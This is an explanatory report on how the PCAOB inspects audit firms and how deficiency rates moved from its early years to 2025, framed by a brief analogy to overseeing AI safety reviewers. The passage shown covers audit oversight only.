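# PCAOB inspections of audit firms, their deficiency rates, and what they suggest about overseeing AI safety reviewers

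## What an audit checks and why Congress created the PCAOB

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a US nonprofit corporation that inspects the accounting firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, about eight months after the energy trader Enron went bankrupt. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed one another. In 2024 the board inspected 171 firms and examined parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

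### Management, auditor and inspector

The US system for checking company accounts has three layers. A company's management prepares the accounts. An audit firm, which the company hires and pays, reviews them and publishes an opinion. The PCAOB then checks a selection of the firm's audits to see whether it did the work needed to support its opinions, but does not audit the companies again. A body that inspected the outside reviewers of AI developers' safety evidence would have the same role as the PCAOB.

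These companies are "issuers", which in practice means they have registered their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators* explains that the SEC requires audited accounts when a company registers to sell new securities and every year after that. Investors cannot go through a company's books themselves, so an auditor's assurance gives them some protection and makes them more willing to invest.

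The weak point is that an audit firm gets its fees from the company whose accounts it may have to reject, not from the investors who rely on its opinion. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $1 million a week from Enron in audit and consultancy fees in the year before the collapse, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). A partner who refused to sign Enron's accounts would have put that income at risk.

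### What the auditor can and cannot check

A company's financial statements are its own summary of what it owns and owes, what it earned and spent, and how its cash moved, with explanatory notes. They include estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. A misstatement is an error or omission in the statements, accidental or fraudulent, and it is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The auditor publishes an opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. The opinion gives reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty, that the statements contain no material misstatement.

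Suppose a company reports $10 million of sales, from 5,000 invoices averaging $2,000 each. The auditor will check only a sample, and can compare each invoice in it with the customer's order, the shipping record and the payment on the bank statement. It can also write to customers to ask what they owe, and look closely at invoices from the last days of the year, when a company short of its target may be tempted to book next year's sales early. A single false invoice for $2,000 would hardly matter to an investor, but $1 million of invented sales would, because that is a tenth of the total.

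Much of the evidence the auditor examines consists of records, reports, estimates and explanations that the company itself produces. Bank statements and customers' replies come from outside and deserve more weight, but the auditor cannot always get them. It also cannot easily discover a private side letter that lets the customer return the goods, or a customer who has agreed to lie. Some kinds of sale leave very little to check. The *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) of the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the profession's self-regulation before the PCAOB, gives the example of software licences. When a customer does not answer a request to confirm a debt, auditors typically turn to the shipping documents, and a software licence has none. On many points the auditor relies on management's word, which it collects in a "management representation letter" that the company's executives sign.

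Auditors also rely on a company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the company's own checks against error and fraud in its accounts. In the example, one control might stop staff from recording a sale without a matching shipping record. If the control works, the auditor has some reason to trust the invoices it didn't sample. The U.S. Congress described such controls in three parts: they keep records that reflect transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, provide reasonable assurance that the company records what it needs to prepare proper accounts, and allow spending only with the authority of management and directors. At larger issuers, the auditor gives a separate opinion on ICFR.

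The audit firm keeps workpapers that document what it tested, what it found and why it reached its conclusion. Inspectors arrive after the audit, so they rely almost entirely on these workpapers and on interviews with the people who did the work.

### Peer review before 2002

From 1977 the profession supervised itself through its national association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Firms that audited public companies joined the institute's SEC Practice Section. By 2001 the section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies. Every three years each member had to undergo peer review, in which other accountants tested its quality control system (the firm-wide policies, training, supervision and monitoring meant to make each audit sound) and looked at a sample of its audits. The Public Oversight Board, a five-member body also created in 1977,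 oversaw the process.

A clean result, which the profession called an "unmodified" report, applied to the firm's quality control system, and the Public Oversight Board stated that it gave no assurance about any individual audit. Reviewers typically left out audits that were the subject of a lawsuit. A separate committee examined those cases to see whether the allegations pointed to a fault in the firm's quality control. It did not interview the people who had carried out the disputed audit and only occasionally read their workpapers. Even so, in a summary of 177 closed cases, the committee noted signs of management fraud in 65, and in 34 of those 65 it questioned whether the auditors had done their job properly.

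The oversight board got its money from the dues of the firms it oversaw. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the board to examine whether firms were obeying the independence rules, which restrict auditors' financial ties to their clients. Four weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had found more than 8,000 violations, of varying seriousness. On 3 May 2000, while the board was preparing its reviews, the SEC Practice Section told the board it would not pay for them, and the work stopped. The SEC and the largest firms then agreed on a narrower set of reviews, but the board never carried them out, and by January 2002 it still had not received documents it had requested the previous July.

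The Panel on Audit Effectiveness and the profession's Peer Review Committee also disagreed about whom peer review was for. The panel, an expert group that reported in August 2000, recommended annual reviews of the largest firms and wanted reviewers to treat the Public Oversight Board, not the firm under review, as their main client. The committee rejected the second idea.

It is harder to establish whether reviewers were too lenient. In January 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* described an unpublished SEC draft report on the system. According to *CFO* magazine's account of that story, exhibits to the draft showed that the largest firms had frequently found major flaws in each other's audits and then publicly given each other high marks. One exhibit was a letter in which Turner criticised PwC's 1999 review of KPMG. An SEC spokeswoman said the draft had "just petered out" when the agency changed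 chairmen (CNN Money, 2002). Because this evidence comes from press coverage of a draft the SEC never issued, it is weaker than the evidence of the dispute over money, which the oversight board itself put on record.

### What the reviewers reported about Andersen

Deloitte conducted Andersen's peer review in 2001. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its results, Enron announced that it would correct its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and for the first half of 2001. Deloitte then extended its review to cover a sample of audits from the Houston office that had handled Enron, as well as Andersen's policies and training on the subjects behind the corrections. These included energy trading contracts and special purpose entities, which are separate legal vehicles that can keep debts off a company's balance sheet. Staff of the Public Oversight Board spent about 700 hours supervising.

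Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report. It had looked at 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality control met professional standards, according to an Andersen statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte's previous review had also reported no problems, in 1998. In 2001 Deloitte did criticize the documentation of some procedures, communication with clients' audit committees (the directors who deal with the auditor) and shortcomings in management representation letters, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002). The oversight board's staff still agreed with the decision to issue a clean report.

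Deloitte had not examined the Enron audits because shareholders had already sued, which excluded those files from the review under the profession's rules. The clean report is therefore weak evidence that Deloitte was lenient. It is better evidence that the review system was badly designed, since anyone who read the public file in January 2002 would have learned nothing about the audits everyone was asking about.

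On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a different regulator without consulting the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board voted to dissolve itself, comparing this to an auditor resigning from a client when it can no longer do its job. In May the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, called the self-regulatory system "broken". GAO's *Accounting Profession* (2002) added that the SEC's supervision had also fallen short and that Congress should create a new body by statute.

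Andersen did not survive either. A federal jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice on 15 June 2002, and it stopped all audit work by the end of August (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The other four of the five largest firms are today's Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose US firms audit about 80% of listed companies by market value.

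Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, argued that people had blamed Andersen before they had the facts, and that the evidence did not support the theory behind both the firm's destruction and the new rules for accountants. She may well have a point about Andersen, but the case against peer review does not depend on what Andersen did at Enron, because the firms had cut off their overseer's funding 18 months before Enron fell.

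### The design of the new board

President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. The PCAOB is legally a private body, and its staff are not federal employees, so it can pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. It has five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants. No member may receive money from an accounting firm apart from a fixed pension.

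The PCAOB's authority starts with registration. A firm must register before it can audit an issuer, and to register it must agree to provide documents and testimony when the PCAOB asks. The earlier Public Oversight Board had spent months trying and failing to get documents from firms that were free to refuse.

The PCAOB also sets the standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence. The Act itself sets a few of their requirements, including that firms keep their workpapers for at least seven years and that a second qualified person approve each audit report before the firm issues it.

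Inspections by the PCAOB's own staff replaced peer review. Every year, the board inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 issuers, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. Each inspection begins with the choice of audits and ends with a published report. The Act expressly allows inspectors to review audits under litigation, so the exclusion that kept Deloitte from seeing the Enron files no longer applies.

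The board can punish violations by censuring a firm, fining it, ordering training, suspending or revoking its registration, and barring individuals from the industry. The Act as passed allowed fines per violation of up to $2 million for a firm and $100,000 for a person, or up to $15 million and $750,000 for intentional or reckless conduct and for repeated negligence. Except in cases of non-cooperation, the board can revoke a registration or bar a person only for this more serious conduct. The Act directs fines to scholarships for accounting students rather than to the board's budget.

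Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a fee on issuers in proportion to their market value. Congress extended the fee to brokers and dealers in 2010. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, which cover the cost of processing their paperwork. The Public Oversight Board had pressed for something similar in its last months, arguing that after the events of May 2000 the funding had to be "beyond the reach of the profession."

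Congress did not apply the same remedy to the audit itself, so companies still pay their auditors. The Act moved the hiring decision from management to the audit committee and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting services to the companies they audit, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

Congress made the new board independent of the accounting firms but not of the SEC. The Public Oversight Board had proposed a regulator whose members could be removed only by a two-thirds vote of their colleagues. Under the Act, the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary. It approves the board's budget and the fee, and no PCAOB rule takes effect without its consent. It can increase, reduce or cancel any penalty the board imposes, and it can take enforcement responsibilities away from the board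 altogether.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the provisions that allowed the SEC to remove board members only for good cause, because they placed the board too far beyond the President's control. The rest of the Act stood. The SEC can now dismiss members at will, and has done so.

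## How an inspection leads to a published finding

A published finding starts when a PCAOB inspector notices a gap in an audit firm's workpapers. The firm can dispute it with the inspectors, then with the board, and finally with the SEC, and nearly all of that argument stays confidential.

### Choosing the firms and the audits

The PCAOB inspects registered accounting firms that work on issuers' audits. More than 1,600 firms worldwide had registered by November 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 issuers, but only 14 of the 171 firms it inspected in 2024 audited that many. Six were the US members of global networks (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton), and the other eight were US firms outside those networks, which the PCAOB calls non-affiliated firms. The PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections* also requires inspectors to examine some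 firms each year that sign no audit reports for issuers but do a substantial part of the work on another firm's audits.

Inspectors decide which audits to examine, and the inspected firm cannot limit or influence the choice, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. They select most audits by risk, looking for companies whose accounts are more likely to contain a material misstatement or whose business is hard to audit. They pick others at random so that firms cannot predict which files they will open. A separate "target team" examines current topics, which at KPMG in 2025 included audit work sent to offshore service centres. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

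The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which 48 were risk-based selections, 12 were random and four came from the target team. All eight audits with a Part I.A deficiency, the most serious kind of audit finding, were in the risk-based group. Over the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inspections, inspectors reported such deficiencies in 31 of 139 risk-based selections at KPMG (22%) and in 5 of the other 47 (11%). Five cases are too few for a precise comparison, but the rate should be higher among risk-based selections if inspectors can tell which audits are difficult.

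### Reading part of a file

Inspectors read only parts of each audit file. They choose "focus areas", which are usually accounts that are large, complex or prone to error, and subjects on which auditors have failed before. They may also add an area because the firm would not expect it. Revenue was the most common choice at KPMG in 2025, when inspectors examined it in 43 of the 64 audits. For each area, they read the workpapers and interview the audit team.

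One finding from the PCAOB's 2025 inspection of Deloitte shows what inspectors look for. It concerns the audit of a materials company, which the PCAOB (2026) calls Issuer B. The company gave its customers discounts and recorded revenue after subtracting them. Deloitte had identified revenue as a fraud risk. To test one of the discount programmes, it used a report that the company had produced, but it did not test the report's accuracy or the company's controls over it.

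Suppose, for example, that the company made $10 million of sales before discounts, and its report listed $400,000 of discounts. The auditor could subtract the discounts from the sales, get $9.6 million, and see that the result matched the accounts. But if customers had earned $900,000 in discounts, the result would still match the accounts, and revenue would be $500,000 too high. To find the error, the auditor would have to compare the report with other evidence, such as customers' contracts and the credits the company had given them.

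The inspectors do not make this comparison themselves, because they have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to its management or books. They could therefore establish that Deloitte had not tested the discount report, but not whether the report was wrong. This omission is common. In its report on EY, the PCAOB (2026) cited the same paragraph of the auditing standard because EY had not tested the accuracy of schedules it relied on, which a financial company had prepared for its insurance disclosures.

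### The comment form and the draft report

Inspectors who suspect a deficiency first discuss it with the firm, which can produce more documents. In a case like Issuer B's, workpapers showing that someone had checked the discount report could resolve the concern. If the inspectors still think there is a deficiency, they describe it in a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the deficiency in the inspection report, and in which part.

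The firm next receives a draft of the whole report and has at least 30 days to respond. The board can adopt the draft, revise it, or send the inspectors back to do more work. It must attach the firm's response to the final report, but the firm can ask it to withhold confidential passages. The board routinely agrees to withhold any passage about a point it has dropped from the draft or an error it has corrected.

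If a firm persuades the board to drop a finding, the finding is not published. This protects the firm from having to defend itself in public against a mistaken accusation, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the dropped findings or judging whether the board was right to drop them. Published findings could fall because audits improved or because the board accepted more of the firms' objections, and readers cannot tell which from the reports alone.

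### Review by the SEC

A firm that disputed an item in the draft report and still disagrees with the final report can ask the SEC to review it. Section 104(h) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*15 USC 7214*) gives the firm 30 days to do so. The firm can also ask the SEC to review a PCAOB decision that the firm has failed to fix its quality control. The statute bars the usual court appeals of the SEC's decision.

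The procedure for SEC review is in Rule 140, which the SEC (2010) adopted eight years after the Act. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, describes it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). The SEC can decline a request for review. If it accepts one, it considers only whether the board's finding was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that makes a reversal unlikely. During the review, the board normally publishes the rest of the report with the disputed passages blacked out.

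Those redactions are the main public sign that a firm has appealed. *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings*, by the law firm King & Spalding, identifies them in several inspection reports from 2024 and 2025 and describes a recent increase in challenges to audit findings. King & Spalding also expects the SEC to be more receptive to challenges than before. It advises audit firms, so it has a commercial interest in encouraging challenges, but anyone can check the redactions in the published reports.

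### What the public can read

The board sends the final report to the firm, the SEC and the state regulators, and publishes a version that leaves some parts out. Deloitte's report is dated 21 May 2026, and the board released it on 13 August with those of the five other global network firms. The 2025 inspections mostly covered audits of financial years that ended in 2024. For a company with a December year-end, the public would learn of a gap in the audit about a year and a half after the auditor signed its opinion.

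The PCAOB's published report identifies each client only by a letter, such as Issuer B, and an industry, and it leaves out the industry if that could reveal the company's name. The Act makes the material that inspectors gather confidential and requires the published report to protect confidential and proprietary information. Anonymity is also fairer to Issuer B, because naming it would cast doubt on accounts that nobody had shown to be wrong. However, Issuer B's shareholders cannot tell that the finding concerns their company. Its audit committee can ask the audit firm, because, as CLS Blue Sky Blog notes, nothing in the Act stops a firm from discussing its inspection findings with a client's audit committee.

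Early in its history, the board decided to publish only the most serious kinds of audit deficiency, according to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. The current four-part report format, which also includes lesser breaches, dates from June 2020, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB inspection reports*.

| Part | Subject | Example from 2025 | Public? | In the deficiency rate? |
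|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.A | The auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed | Deloitte did not test Issuer B's discount report | Yes | Yes |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | KPMG's published audit report described procedures that it had not performed | Yes | No |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules | Deloitte provided services that audit committees had not approved in advance | Yes | No |
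| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | Confidential at publication | Only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months | No |

In Part I.A, the PCAOB sorts audits into three groups. The most serious group is audits with an incorrect opinion, where the inspection led the company to restate its accounts or the auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on ICFR. The other two are audits with several deficiencies and audits with one. Issuer B is in the middle group because the inspectors also found that Deloitte had no reasonable basis for the assumptions behind its own estimate of how much customers would fail to pay.

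Much of Part I.C depends on what the firms report about themselves. For a 12-month period, Deloitte reported 110 possible breaches of the independence rules, EY 105 and KPMG 19. Many involved investments in companies that the firm audited. The PCAOB warns against comparing these totals, partly because they depend on how well each firm monitors its own staff.

### Quality control and the 12-month deadline

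Part II covers the firm as a whole rather than individual audits. Inspectors look at how leaders run the firm, how it pays and promotes partners, how it decides whether to accept a risky client, and what its own internal inspections find. They also look for patterns in the audit deficiencies. If several teams relied on untested company reports, for example, inspectors would consider whether the firm's guidance was the cause.

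The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to fix the problem. It sends evidence to the PCAOB's director of inspections, who makes a recommendation, and the board decides whether the fix is satisfactory. The Act forbids publication if it is; otherwise, the board publishes the criticism after the firm has had a chance to go to the SEC. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released previously secret portions of two inspection reports for this reason. An earlier batch included a June 2023 report on Fruci & Associates II.

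The threat of publicity gives firms a reason to fix problems, but when no criticism is published, investors cannot tell whether the PCAOB had none or the firm fixed the problem in time. Investors cannot infer this from Part I either, because the PCAOB states that audit deficiencies, even in combination, do not imply a criticism in Part II.

### What the firm must do about the audit

The firm has to address a deficient audit well before the 12 months are over. It must consider whether it can still support its opinion, and it may need to do the missing work. For Issuer B, the obvious step would be to test the discount report. If the extra work uncovers a problem, the firm may have to tell management that the accounts or the report on ICFR need to change, and try to stop investors from relying on its earlier opinion. One company audited by KPMG corrected a misstatement in a later filing in connection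 with the 2024 inspection, and another did so in connection with the 2023 inspection.

An appeal does not suspend these duties. Hamilton (2010) reported in *SEC Senior Official Advises Audit Firms on When to Seek Interim Commission* that John Offenbacher of the SEC's accounting staff warned firms, three months after Rule 140 took effect, not to use a review as a reason to delay.

Inspectors may check a sample of a firm's corrections. If the firm does not act, the board can criticize its quality control or discipline the firm. A published finding is not itself a ruling that anyone committed misconduct. Such a ruling requires the inspectors to refer the case to the PCAOB's enforcement division, which runs a separate process, or to the SEC or another authority.

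### Calculating the deficiency rate

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. Deloitte's 2025 rate was 4.7%, because three of its 64 inspected audits, including Issuer B's, had such a deficiency. One more deficient audit among the 64 would have raised the rate by about 1.6 percentage points. If the board had dropped the finding about the discount report, the rate would have stayed the same, because Issuer B's audit had a second Part I.A deficiency.

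To calculate a deficiency rate for a group of firms, the PCAOB adds up their audits. EY also had three deficient audits in 2025 and PwC had six, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. With KPMG's eight, the Big Four had 20 out of 256, or 7.8%. Some of the rates the board's staff publish are estimates, because when reports are unfinished, the staff count an audit as deficient if it has a comment form that they expect to lead to a Part I.A finding.

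The deficiency rate counts each deficient audit once, however serious its deficiencies are. In one KPMG audit, a company sold several goods or services under a single contract and had to divide the price among them, which affects when it can record revenue. KPMG did not test the company's controls over these decisions or do any other work to evaluate them. In another audit, KPMG's only Part I.A deficiency was that it had not identified and tested controls over whether certain inventory existed. An audit that had missed a material misstatement would also count once.

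The deficiency rate also doesn't reflect the number of deficiencies in each audit. The PCAOB lists how often it cites each auditing standard in Part I.A, and for KPMG those citations totaled 79 in the 2023 inspection, 53 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The number of deficient audits went from 15 to 13 to 8. Citations thus fell by almost three quarters between 2023 and 2025, while deficient audits fell by about half. Citations are a crude measure too, since a small omission can count as much as a large one, but here they show an improvement that the rate understates.

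The deficiency rate leaves out most audits. Deloitte reported in its independence disclosures that 67 issuers made up about 3% of its issuer audits, which implies a total of roughly 2,200. On that estimate, the 64 inspections covered around 3% of Deloitte's audits. The PCAOB states that its selections are not a representative sample. Inspectors favour risky audits, so the rate probably overstates how often they would find a deficiency in audits chosen at random. But they also leave much of each file unread, so some audits counted as free of Part I.A deficiencies may have one in the unread part.

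## Deficiency rates from the first inspections to 2025

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors found a Part I.A deficiency in 23% of the audits they examined. The rate was 29% in 2020 and 46% in 2023. It also varies widely by type of firm. In 2025 it was 8% at the Big Four and 58% at non-affiliated firms outside the United States.

### Before 2020

The PCAOB began in 2003 with limited inspections of the four largest firms. These are a poor baseline because they gave inspectors fewer chances to find deficiencies. Rates at the largest firms were high in the early 2010s, when inspectors began focusing on audits of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). An audit goes in Part I.A even if the auditor lacked sufficient evidence only for its separate opinion on ICFR. Some of the deficiencies found in those years may therefore reflect the inspectors' new focus rather than a decline in the auditors'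 work.

The rates then fell, and the Big Four's was 12% by 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Rates fell in other countries too. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), an association of national regulators that includes the PCAOB, has surveyed its members about their inspection findings since 2014. Inspectors had at least one finding in 47% of the audits they examined that year and in 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. IFIAR's members each run their own inspections, so a change in the PCAOB's methods alone is unlikely to account for a decline of that size.

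### The rise to 2023 and the fall to 2025

The Big Four's deficiency rate more than doubled in the two years after 2020, as Thomson Reuters reported. The rate for all firms rose every year until 2023.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% (first estimate 39%) | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

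The PCAOB has described the increase as a trend "coming out of the pandemic". The timing partly fits, since the 2021 inspections were the first to deal mainly with accounts for 2020. But the all-firm rate was still rising in the 2023 inspections, which covered accounts for 2022, by which time auditors could visit their clients again. When the rate fell in 2024, the PCAOB's staff credited the larger firms with bringing teams together on site for part of the week, training junior staff more, strengthening the central offices that advise on audit quality, and supervising more closely. The staff based these explanations on their inspections and on talks with the firms, and did not test them separately.

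The PCAOB released its staff report on the 2025 inspections on 22 October 2026, according to its *All Academics Updates*. Jha (2026) reported in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that inspectors had examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. The Big Four's deficiency rate fell by 12 percentage points in one year, twice as much as the year before. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculated that the rate would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued.

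The gap is too large to be due to chance. If a fifth of the Big Four's audits had still been deficient, inspectors would have expected to find about 51 deficient audits, give or take a dozen, among the 256 they examined, but they reported 20. Either the audits were better, or the PCAOB had changed how it chose or judged them. The cause is disputed, and the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still working to identify the factors behind the results.

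### The six largest US firms

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The 2025 figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026), and the earlier ones come from the PCAOB's staff. All six firms improved in both 2024 and 2025. EY had the highest deficiency rate of the Big Four in 2023 and 2024, then tied with Deloitte for the lowest in 2025. Inspectors examined 64 EY audits in 2025 and found three deficient, compared with about 18 if its 2024 rate had continued.

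BDO's deficiency rate fell the most in percentage points, from 86% to 34%, but about a third of the audits inspected at BDO and at Grant Thornton were still deficient in 2025. Those two firms raised the combined rate for the six US global network firms to 13%, compared with 8% for the Big Four alone.

The all-firm rate of 23% gives the Big Four less weight than their share of the market. They accounted for 256 of the 780 inspected audits, or about a third. But they audit roughly 80% of the market by value, and 51% of the companies that must file audited accounts with the SEC, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Aandeel big four op Amerikaanse controlemarkt stabiel* (2026), a Dutch news item on figures from the data firm Ideagen Audit Analytics. (The 51% leaves out blank-cheque companies, which are shells that raise money to buy another business.) Of the Big Four's inspected audits, 20 were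 deficient, or about 8%, compared with about 30% for all other firms. Weighting the two groups by the number of companies they audit would give an overall rate of about 19% for 2025, and weighting them by market value would give about 12%. None of these figures is an estimate for all audits, but an investor with a broad portfolio of large US companies has more reason to look at the 12% than the 23%.

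### Smaller and foreign firms

| Category of firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US global network firms (six) | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| US non-affiliated firms, inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| US non-affiliated firms, inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US global network firms | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US non-affiliated firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

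Firms outside the six networks had higher deficiency rates throughout, except in 2025, when the annually inspected non-affiliated firms did better than the networks' non-US members. ICFR cannot explain the gap, because most audits that include an opinion on ICFR are at global network firms, according to the PCAOB. A typical non-affiliated firm therefore had one opinion to support per audit, while a network firm often had two.

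Non-US global network firms were the only category whose deficiency rate rose in 2025. The two-point increase means little, because the PCAOB inspects these firms about every three years and mostly inspected different ones in 2025 than in 2024. Still, they belong to the same networks as the US firms whose combined rate halved.

### BF Borgers and the fall from 52% to 18%

The annually inspected non-affiliated firms had the sharpest fall in deficiency rate of any category, after three years of almost no change (their rate in 2022 was 51%). The group is small, so a change of membership could shift its rate substantially. In 2023 it consisted of eight firms: Marcum, RSM, Crowe, WithumSmith+Brown, Moss Adams, Baker Tilly, Cohen & Company and BF Borgers. The SEC barred BF Borgers from auditing public companies in May 2024, after charging it with massive fraud.

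The PCAOB removed BF Borgers from the group and added another firm before calculating the 52% rate for 2024, so the removal did not contribute to the fall to 18% in 2025. The removal may have affected the comparison between 2023 and 2024, when the rate seemed to stand still. If all eight firms had supplied the same number of audits in 2023, and all of BF Borgers' audits had been deficient, the other seven firms would have had a rate of about 46%. The 52% for 2024 would then mean that the rest of the group, with its new member, had done worse.

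Mergers have changed the group again since then. Accountancy Vanmorgen noted that Marcum has joined CBIZ CPAs and Moss Adams has joined Baker Tilly. A merger mostly moves audits from one firm's name to another's, so it should not remove many deficient audits from the group's total.

A rough calculation limits how much of the fall could have come from firms joining or leaving the group. In a group of eight equal-sized firms with a combined rate of 52%, if two firms whose audits were all deficient left, the other six would still have a rate of 36%. Bringing the rate down to 18% would require four such firms to leave, or about 15 firms with no deficient audits to join. The real firms differ in size, but the changes required are so large that most of the fall must have happened within firms that stayed in the group, or in how the PCAOB inspected them.

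### Other limits on comparing years

The PCAOB inspects smaller firms on a three-year cycle, so the fall from 53% to 32% among smaller US firms compares two different sets of firms. But the rate fell in two successive years, and the three annual groups together should include most firms in the category. For the change of firms to explain the fall, the PCAOB would have to have inspected the weakest firms first and the strongest last, which would be an odd coincidence.

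Changes in the mix of firm categories could also distort the all-firm rate, but the effect in 2025 was negligible. The PCAOB inspected 28 fewer firms than in 2024. Because only about 14 firms are on an annual inspection schedule, most of the drop must have been among smaller firms, which have higher rates. Applying each category's 2025 rate to the number of audits inspected in that category in 2024 still gives an overall rate of about 23%.

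The choice of audits within each firm is harder to adjust for. Between 2022 and 2024, inspectors selected about three quarters of the audits they reviewed at annually inspected firms based on risk, and what they consider risky changes with the economy. Their priorities for the 2024 inspections included regional banks, companies making acquisitions, and companies holding debt secured on commercial property. If the audits selected for risk one year are harder than those selected the next, the deficiency rate can fall even though the auditors have not improved.

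Randomly chosen audits avoid this problem, and the PCAOB's staff published separate results for them.

| Selection method | Part I.A, 2023 | Part I.A, 2024 | Any deficiency, 2023 | Any deficiency, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | 40% | 37% | 67% | 74% |
| Random | 39% | 19% | 67% | 76% |

In 2023, audits that inspectors selected for risk were hardly more likely to be deficient than those selected at random. In 2024, the deficiency rate among random selections was half the rate among risk-based ones. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary audits had improved by 2024, because the inspectors' judgement of risk did not affect which audits were in the random group. However, that group is small, at roughly a fifth of selections at the annually inspected firms, and the rate among risk-based selections fell by only three percentage points.

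The last two columns of the table also count the lesser breaches in Parts I.B and I.C. The share of inspected audits with a deficiency of any kind rose to about three quarters in 2024, while the share with a Part I.A deficiency fell. One possible reason is that the PCAOB began performing certain procedures on every audit it inspected that year, and inspectors who check the same points in every file will find more small breaches. Another is that inspectors put some faults in Part I.B that they would once have put in Part I.A. No one can separate these two effects using the published totals.

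Revisions to the staff's estimates matter less. The final 2024 rates were lower than the first estimates by one percentage point for all firms combined, two for non-US global network firms and three for the smaller US firms. If the 2025 figures change by similar amounts, the tables above will still show declines.

### Audits of brokers and dealers

The PCAOB also inspects the auditors of brokers and dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. It found faults in 66% of the audits it selected in 2025, compared with more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The sample was small, with 103 audits at 61 firms, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The most common problems were in testing revenue, evaluating audit results and examining journal entries, the individual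 bookkeeping records through which someone can alter the accounts by hand.

Bloomberg Tax describes the 66% as audits that failed to meet US standards. That description is looser than the definition of a Part I.A deficiency, so the figure may include lesser faults and is not directly comparable with the 23% for issuers. According to Accounting Today, rates fell most at auditors that do many such engagements and less at those that do only a few. The pattern for issuers is similar. The PCAOB still runs these inspections under an interim programme, and Logothetis wants a permanent one by early 2027.

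### Results from other regulators

Canada's regulator, the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB), had significant findings in 23% of the 120 audit files it inspected in 2025 (CPAB, 2026). This matches the PCAOB's all-firm rate only by coincidence, because "significant finding" is CPAB's own category and the two bodies inspect different firms. CPAB's rate was 34% in 2023 and 24% in 2024, so nearly all of Canada's improvement came a year before the steepest fall in the PCAOB's rate. It also came before CPAB published its first reports on individual firms in March 2026.

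In IFIAR's survey, by contrast, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose every year after its low of 26% in 2022 and reached 35% in 2025, one percentage point more than in 2024. The survey covers audits by firms affiliated with the six largest global networks, which include the Big Four, and it incorporates results from the PCAOB and CPAB. An IFIAR finding need not meet the Part I.A definition, and the set of audits that each regulator inspects changes from year to year, so the 35% figure is a poor basis for comparing foreign auditors with American ones.

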